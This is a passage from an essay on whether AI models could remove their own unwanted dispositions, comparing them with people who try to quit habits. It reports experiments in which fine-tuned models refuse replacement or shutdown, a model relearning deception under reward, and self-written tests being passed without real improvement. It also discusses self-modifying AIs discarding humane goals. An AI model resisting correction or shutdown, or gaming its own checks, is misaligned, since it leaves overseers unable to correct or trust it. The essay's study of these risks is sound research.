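Retraining changes a model's weights but doesn't necessarily erase a disposition. Nearly all the agents' methods against sycophancy trained the small model on its own answers in which it had not given in to the user. The model could evidently give such answers already, and training made them more common. The sycophantic tendency may have become weaker, or a stronger tendency may now override it.

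Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that the usual training against bias has reduced open bias but not hidden bias, leaving the underlying association intact. They cite a study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans positively when asked directly. But when the only clue to a speaker's race was dialect, several models gave speakers of African American English lower-status jobs and were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death.

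This looks much like the case of a person who sincerely rejects racism but still shows implicit bias. But the paper is a commentary, not a new experiment, and it shares two authors with the study of self-preference. It also doesn't show that training can never change the hidden associations. Most developers have trained models to give acceptable answers to direct questions, and training aimed at decisions about dialect might work better. The agents took a step in that direction by using several different tests at once.

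A removed disposition could also come back. Developers often train a model further after correcting its behaviour, for example by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and training strengthens those that earn a reward. A model that has learned not to deceive might learn to do it again if deception helped it finish its tasks. Chen and colleagues showed how much behaviour can change in a few days, but they did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive training of this kind.

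The relearning test described earlier for habits would be cleaner in models than in people. Researchers could teach a copy of a model a harmless quirk, such as ending every answer with a proverb, and then train it until the quirk disappeared. They could then compare how many examples the copy needed to relearn the quirk with how many the original model needed to learn it.

### Which changes would a model refuse?

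A model might be able to remove a disposition but refuse to. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) found that what a model accepts depends partly on what it has learned to call "I". Hao and Ho fine-tuned five models on short questions and answers about identity. In one version, the model learned that it was its weights and would end when no copy of them existed. In others, it learned that it was the currently running process, its whole family of models, its goal, or its preferences, defined in the training text as "the dispositions you have". Each version used 1,200 examples, none of which covered what the model should want or do.

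The researchers then told each model that it was checking records for a company and that the operator proposed a change. The new arrangement would do the job equally well, and the model could approve the change or decline it. The table shows how much more often the fine-tuned models declined than the original ones, averaged over the five models:

| What "I" referred to | Proposed change | Rise in refusals (percentage points) |
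|---|---|---|
| The weights | Replace them and delete every copy | 45 |
| The running process | End it and let a new process take over | 52 |
| The family of models | Delete its other members and develop no more | 27 |
| The goal | Replace it with a different one | 8 |
| The preferences | Replace them with different ones | 24 |

The training did not make the models refuse proposals more often in general. When a proposal concerned something a model had not learned to identify with, refusals fell in 14 of 20 cases. Models that identified with their weights even accepted being shut down and having those weights deleted in 74 per cent of their answers if an identical copy would take over their work, but in only 18 per cent if the replacement was an unrelated model.

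The last two rows of the table matter most for removing dispositions, and the figure for goals is uncertain. One of the five original models, gpt-oss, usually declined to answer questions about itself and gave a clear decision on the change of goal in only 9 of 64 attempts, so its refusal rate before the training could easily be wrong by 30 percentage points. An error that large would move the average for all five models by 6 points, which is most of the 8-point rise.

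All the scenarios were hypothetical. The models had no access to their own weights and nothing happened when they declined, so their answers are stated preferences and may not match what they would do. Hao and Ho trained each version only once and did not test whether the effect survives further training.

The researchers also asked the models how they would set up a more capable successor. Given a choice between passing on their present preferences and giving the successor different ones, the models that identified with their preferences chose to pass them on in 96 per cent of answers. The original models did so in 98 per cent, so the tendency existed before the training.

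Nobody gave the models a reason to think that the new preferences were better, and most people would also decline to exchange their preferences for an unspecified set, so these refusals don't show that models try to keep dispositions they reject. In a more relevant experiment, researchers would ask a model which of its tendencies it would be better without, then offer to remove one it had named and one it hadn't. If the model accepted both offers equally often, its criticism of a tendency would seem to have little influence on whether it agrees to have that tendency removed.

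## Where does the comparison between people and a self-modifying AI hold, and where does it fail?

People often fail to remove a disposition because they can't directly change whatever produces it, or because they have to keep up the effort for months. An AI system that could edit itself might have neither problem. But it would still have to notice the disposition, find out what produces it and keep wanting to remove it, and it could fail at these tasks in much the same ways as people do.

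### An AI that fixes its own flaws

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, discuss how an AI might treat its own dispositions in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that present systems cannot redesign themselves at will and understand their own weights no better than people understand their neurons, but they expect this to change. A future AI might learn to read and edit its weights, or design a successor that is easier to understand. It would then have a reason to improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

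The AI would have to decide what counts as a flaw using only the preferences it already had. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, another page of the supplement, gives two examples. An AI that keeps making overconfident predictions about biology experiments has a reason to correct this, since bad predictions hinder almost any goal. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall has no reason to drop that goal, because keeping it leads to more giant cheesecakes.

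People value their curiosity for its own sake, but a self-modifying AI that did not might delete it. Yudkowsky and Soares regard curiosity as a rough substitute for working out what a piece of information is worth. Suppose an AI could spend two hours on a question, with a 10 per cent chance of saving 50 hours later. The expected saving is five hours, so it should investigate. If the chance were 2 per cent, the expected saving would be one hour, and it should not investigate, however interesting the question. An AI that can do this calculation reliably doesn't need an impulse to investigate.

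This argument is strong because it assumes only that the AI prefers a replacement for its curiosity and is able to make the change. The AI doesn't have to suffer from its curiosity or be ashamed of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares mean the comparison as a warning to people who hope that a badly designed AI will become wise enough to correct its own goals to suit us. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* answers the related view that any sufficiently smart AI would have human-like emotions. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could discard kindness just as it could discard curiosity, so it might undo in an afternoon whatever humane goals its developers had managed to give it.

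Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that people don't change so tidily. Someone who drives to a shop only to buy groceries may become fond of the drive after a hundred trips, and miss it when she moves. An AI might similarly grow attached to an impulse that was once only useful. They reply that an AI's complications will probably be different from ours, and no easier to predict.

Another objection to the argument is that an AI might prefer to be without an impulse and still fail to get rid of it, as people usually do. In the Ontario survey, only about one serious attempt in twenty led to a year without smoking. Tibetan monastics who denied that the self lasts were still afraid of death. It seems reasonable to expect an AI to find it hard too, but only if it would fail for the same reasons.

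### Can people tell us about other minds?

In 2022 the AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that people are a neglected source of evidence for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend. They start from the values that real people have, such as the care that some feel for diamonds and many feel for dogs. Turner and Pope think that our genes supply only crude rewards and that each brain builds such values by learning, so there must be some explanation of how it does this. A researcher who starts instead from an imaginary, mathematically ideal agent has no guarantee that anything like it could exist.

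Proponents of the comparison want to find out what makes dispositions hard for people to remove, then ask whether the same mechanism would exist in an AI, much as aircraft designers learned from birds without copying them. On this view, we can learn little about AI from the low success rate of smokers who try to quit until we know why the other attempts failed. Failures caused by nicotine withdrawal wouldn't carry over to AI, but failures that occur because new learning leaves old learning in place might, since neural networks also learn from experience.

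Critics doubt the evidence is usable, because psychologists can explain very little about people in this much detail. Some also think people treat each other decently partly because they have roughly equal power, which people and a very powerful AI would not have.

The most important objection here is that human values may look stable only because people cannot change themselves much. Given the means, they might drift towards values they now find repugnant. Turner replies with a thought experiment in which he has a range of pills that could change his values, and he understands what each would do. He doubts he would choose one that made him value something he now opposes, such as killing. This is persuasive for a single pill whose effects he understands, but less so for a long series of pills, each of which changes him only slightly and also changes how he judges the next.

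Turner makes a similar point about AI in a reply to Soares under *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He argues that an agent that chooses whatever leads to more diamonds will not adopt new values that lead to fewer, although he accepts that this can go wrong. So the two sides agree that an AI would judge a change by the preferences it already has, but they disagree about how well anyone can predict where those preferences will lead.

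They also picture the AI differently. Pope and Turner helped to develop shard theory, which treats a mind as a collection of desires that form separately and become active in different situations. In an interview with Pope, the podcast AXRP (2023) presented the theory as an alternative to the idea that superhuman AI will single-mindedly and consistently pursue one goal. Turner wrote in a note added to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* in December 2022 that it seems extremely hard to build an agent that reflects on its values and settles on maximising one simple thing, such as diamonds.

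If shard theory is right, a self-modifying AI would be more like Frankfurt's unwilling addict than like the cheesecake baker. One of its desires might lead it to reject another, but only in some situations, and it might change its mind before finishing the edit.

### Seven differences

The philosopher Peter Suber (2002) argues in *Saving Machines From Themselves* that people mostly know what to do about an unwanted desire but struggle to do it, whereas a self-modifying machine would struggle to work out which changes to its code would reduce the desire. Once it knew, making those changes would be a huge but almost clerical job that took no will-power.

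He is too generous to people, since nobody knows a reliable way to erase a phobia or a racial bias. But he is probably right that carrying out a known remedy would be easier for a machine. The table takes the main differences separately:

| Difference | What a self-editing AI could do | Effect on the chance of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Read and change its own weights | Raises it |
| Precision | Set a single weight to an exact value | Leaves it open |
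| Speed | Make dozens of attempts in a day | Raises it |
| Copies | Try a change on a copy first | Raises it |
| Undoing | Go back to an earlier version | Makes attempts more likely, but lasting removal less certain |
| Cues and withdrawal | Avoid withdrawal, but not cues | Raises it for cravings, otherwise leaves it open |
| Control | Only what its developers permit | Lowers it |

An AI with full access to its weights could read them all but might not understand them. The law professor Peter Salib explains in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that the goals a system picks up in training are scattered across billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret. Suber expected machines to have precise tools well before they knew how to use them. He thought a machine might soon work out how to enlarge its memory but would need a lot of trial and error to learn to make funnier jokes. He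 was imagining a program made of readable lines of code, and weights are much harder to read, so his point is stronger now. Access still helps an AI that doesn't understand its weights, because it can retrain itself on examples of the behaviour it wants. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment changed other models by training them, without finding the weights responsible.

Precision is of limited use to a self-modifying AI, because a precise change can also affect things it was not meant to alter. The brain injuries that ended smoking suggest that a disposition can depend on a whole network. If an AI's disposition likewise depends on weights that it uses for other things, changing those weights precisely will not protect its other abilities.

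Speed could make a great difference, because an AI could repeat its attempts much faster than a person. The smoker in the earlier example, who tries to quit twice a year, makes forty attempts in twenty years and has an 87 per cent chance of quitting in that time. Chen and colleagues' agents could train a small model in about half an hour. At that pace, an AI could make forty attempts in twenty hours.

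But speed also produces false successes. If a useless change has a 5 per cent chance of passing the AI's test by luck, the chance that at least one of forty useless changes will pass is 87 per cent. The AI would therefore have to retest any change that passes, using new questions. A person who tries twice a year hardly has this problem.

Copies would make such testing much easier. Suber suggests that a machine could try a change on a copy of itself, then delete the copy, keep both versions, adopt the change or let the copy replace it. The AI could also put the copy back into the old conditions thousands of times, which would distinguish erasure from override far better than waiting to see whether a smoker relapses. However, a copy that passes every test may still go wrong in a situation nobody thought to try.

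An AI that can undo a mistake should be more willing to try changing itself. Suber also suggests giving a change a time limit, so that a bad one lapses automatically. But a back-up that restores a lost ability can also restore the unwanted disposition, and the changed AI may not want to go back. Suber compares restoring it by force to "deprogramming" a Methodist who has become a Muslim on the grounds that the earlier Methodist would not have agreed to the conversion.

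An AI doesn't go through nicotine withdrawal, and lack of sleep doesn't weaken its instruction to override a tendency. But cues could still trigger the tendency, because a language model's response depends on the text it receives. For example, some models showed a racial bias in response to dialect that they didn't show in response to direct questions. An AI could search for such cues much faster than a person could, but it would have trouble knowing whether it had found them all.

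All of this depends on who controls the means of editing. Nobody can stop a smoker from throwing away her cigarettes, but a company can stop a model from changing its own weights. Suber thinks it is permissible for people to impose such limits to protect others, for example by preventing an AI from experimenting on itself while it is flying a plane. He leaves unsettled the harder question of whether they may do so for the AI's own good. This control makes an AI less likely to remove a disposition from itself, but its developers might remove the disposition instead, whether or not the AI rejects it.

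Much of what looks like self-improvement in people may come from outside pressure. *Alignment is social* argues that getting self-interested people to act for the good of others is the basic alignment problem of human societies. In Heyman's account, addicts often stop because of money, the police or their children's respect. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that society's norms and institutions do not constrain AI systems. An AI without such pressures would have fewer reasons to change, but also less reason to reject a harmless disposition. Many gay people rejected their orientation because their church condemned them.

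### What an AI could still get wrong

An AI could notice a disposition without being able to find what produces it. If it read its old conversations, it might see that it keeps giving in to users who are wrong, but still not know which weights to change or what training would help. Smokers have a similar problem when they know they want a cigarette but not which cue set off the craving.

An AI's description of itself could also be wrong. In the summer of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares asked the free version of ChatGPT how it would like to be different. Its answers included remembering previous conversations better. They consider this uninformative, because language models will also say that they are hungry. An AI that acted on such answers might try to remove faults it didn't have.

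A self-modifying AI could change its judgement of a disposition instead of removing the disposition. Suber uses Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires to explain how. Suppose a machine craves something, wants to stop craving it, and has a button that would remove the craving. If the craving is stronger than the wish to be rid of it, the machine will not press the button. If the wish makes it feel guilty, it may delete the wish. Suber concludes that self-modification favours the stronger desire, not the one the machine would endorse on reflection.

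People can gradually come to accept a disposition they once rejected, as when smokers who relapse start to believe again that smoking relaxes them. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise describe drug addiction as a spiral of changes to oneself, each of which makes the next more likely. An AI might need only one edit to stop objecting to a craving. Anyone who then asked only whether it had unwanted dispositions would count it as a success, even though it still had the craving.

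Suber's conclusion needs qualifying because desires vary in strength from day to day. A smoker who has a 99 per cent chance of resisting on any given day has only about a 37 per cent chance of resisting for 100 days in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰). An AI that could edit its desires by pressing a button would need to act on its better judgement only once to delete a craving, but it could also act on the craving once and delete its objection instead. Easy editing could therefore make the result depend on which desire happened to be stronger at the first opportunity.

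An AI's test scores could improve without its behaviour improving, as happened with many methods that lowered people's implicit bias scores. An AI that wrote its own test of honesty and trained itself until it passed might only have learned to pass the test. This doesn't always happen, since Chen and colleagues' agents produced improvements that carried over to tests they had never seen. But the researchers in that experiment kept the test questions secret, which would be hard for an AI to do with a test it wrote for itself.

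Finally, the disposition could return. A fear can come back after exposure therapy because the original learning survives. In an AI, even a completely removed disposition could return if the conditions that first produced it remained. Suppose an AI replaces its curiosity with slow calculations of the value of information. If its developers then trained it to finish tasks quickly, the training might reward a quick impulse to investigate, and so produce curiosity again.

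### The chain with better tools

The invented figures for people gave about a one in twenty chance of noticing a disposition, judging it unwanted, trying to remove it, succeeding and keeping the result. Suppose that an AI is no better than people at the first two steps, but completes each of the other three 90 per cent of the time:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.52

These figures are also invented, but they describe the many dispositions of one system instead of many people with the same disposition. The AI would permanently remove about half of these dispositions. It would remove about 73 per cent of those it had noticed and rejected, compared with 7.5 per cent for people.

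Noticing and judging now limit the result, because the total could not rise above 72 per cent (0.9 × 0.8) even if the last three steps never failed. Perfect self-knowledge would add about 20 percentage points to the AI's total, compared with only about two for the human figure. If the AI noticed only half of its dispositions, its total would fall to 29 per cent with the same tools.

People notice their cravings easily but often miss their biases. If the same is true of an AI, it would be best at removing the dispositions least likely to mislead it. A bias in how it weighs evidence, for example, could also affect how it weighs the evidence that it is biased.

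The chain also counts every disposition the AI decides to keep as a failed removal, although the AI may be right to keep some. If thousands of copies run on the same weights, they will all keep a disposition or all lose it, so one bad judgement, unlike a smoker's decision to keep smoking, could affect far more than one mind.

### Why an able system might leave itself alone

The 90 per cent figure for attempts may be much too high, because an AI that could change itself might think doing so too dangerous. Salib starts from a standard argument that an AI more capable than its makers could destroy them if its goals differed from theirs. He argues that this should also worry an AI considering creating a more capable AI, even if the new one would be an improved version of itself.

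Salib's example is an AI that makes paper clips. If it builds a more capable AI with a copy of its own goal, and each counts only the clips it makes itself, it has created a competitor. It could instead retrain itself with the same reward as before. But training can produce a goal that only correlates with the reward. In one experiment he describes, an AI in a virtual world earned rewards for opening chests. Each chest needed a key, and keys were always scarce. When researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, though half were useless.

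The paper clip AI may similarly have learned to care about bending metal, and retraining might produce a version that prefers to cast its clips in a mould. The new version would make more paper clips, but the original AI would regard the change as a disaster. It could not simply copy its love of bending into the new version, because it doesn't know which weights contain that love.

Salib thinks that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising this danger, improving itself, and making sure that an improved version shares its goals. He expects that it will most likely recognise the danger first and learn to preserve its goals last, since most people can follow the argument about danger, few can improve an AI, and nobody knows how to guarantee its goals. An AI at about the human level would then stop improving itself until it could preserve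 its goals. If it learned to preserve its goals before it could improve itself, it would have no reason to wait.

Salib is writing about AIs becoming more capable, which is riskier than removing one disposition. An AI that deleted an unwanted impulse from a copy of itself could compare the copy with the original before adopting the change. It might accept a small risk to its other goals to remove an impulse that interfered with them. His argument is more worrying for dispositions that an AI can remove only by extensive retraining.

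He also considers how AI might improve anyway. An AI might improve by accident, or several AIs might improve themselves because each fears that the others will, although he thinks AIs could avoid this race by showing each other their code. People might also keep building more capable systems regardless of what existing ones prefer. People already do this despite knowing the risks, which suggests that recognising a danger may not make an AI hold back either.

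Current models provide only weak evidence about this. Claude Sonnet 5 helped train a more capable model, but it was not replacing itself. Hao and Ho's models refused much more often to let anyone replace their weights after they had learned to identify with those weights. An AI's caution may therefore depend on what it regards as itself, as well as on its goals.

Suber worries about a more ordinary danger, that a machine will make a mistake. One misplaced parenthesis in its code could leave it paralysed, or too confused to understand what had gone wrong. A machine trying to cure its migraines might end up unable to stop giving itself migraines, though it still found them unbearable. He thinks trial and error would be about as dangerous for a machine that edits itself while running as it is in brain surgery.

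Working on a copy removes most of that danger, but the machine could still approve of a bad result. Suber describes a machine that changes its code to pursue one desire and acquires a second as a side effect. It then changes its code again to pursue the second and acquires a third. It agrees to every step, yet it could end up with desires that it would have found abhorrent at the start. Turner's example of the pills has this weakness, since each version judges only the next change.

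A back-up of the original machine is little help if the modified version is content to stay as it is. Suber therefore suggests that a machine could write a kind of living will before modifying itself, stating when others should restore the original. The will would have to define a botched change, so the machine would need to know in advance which of its dispositions it would be wrong to lose.
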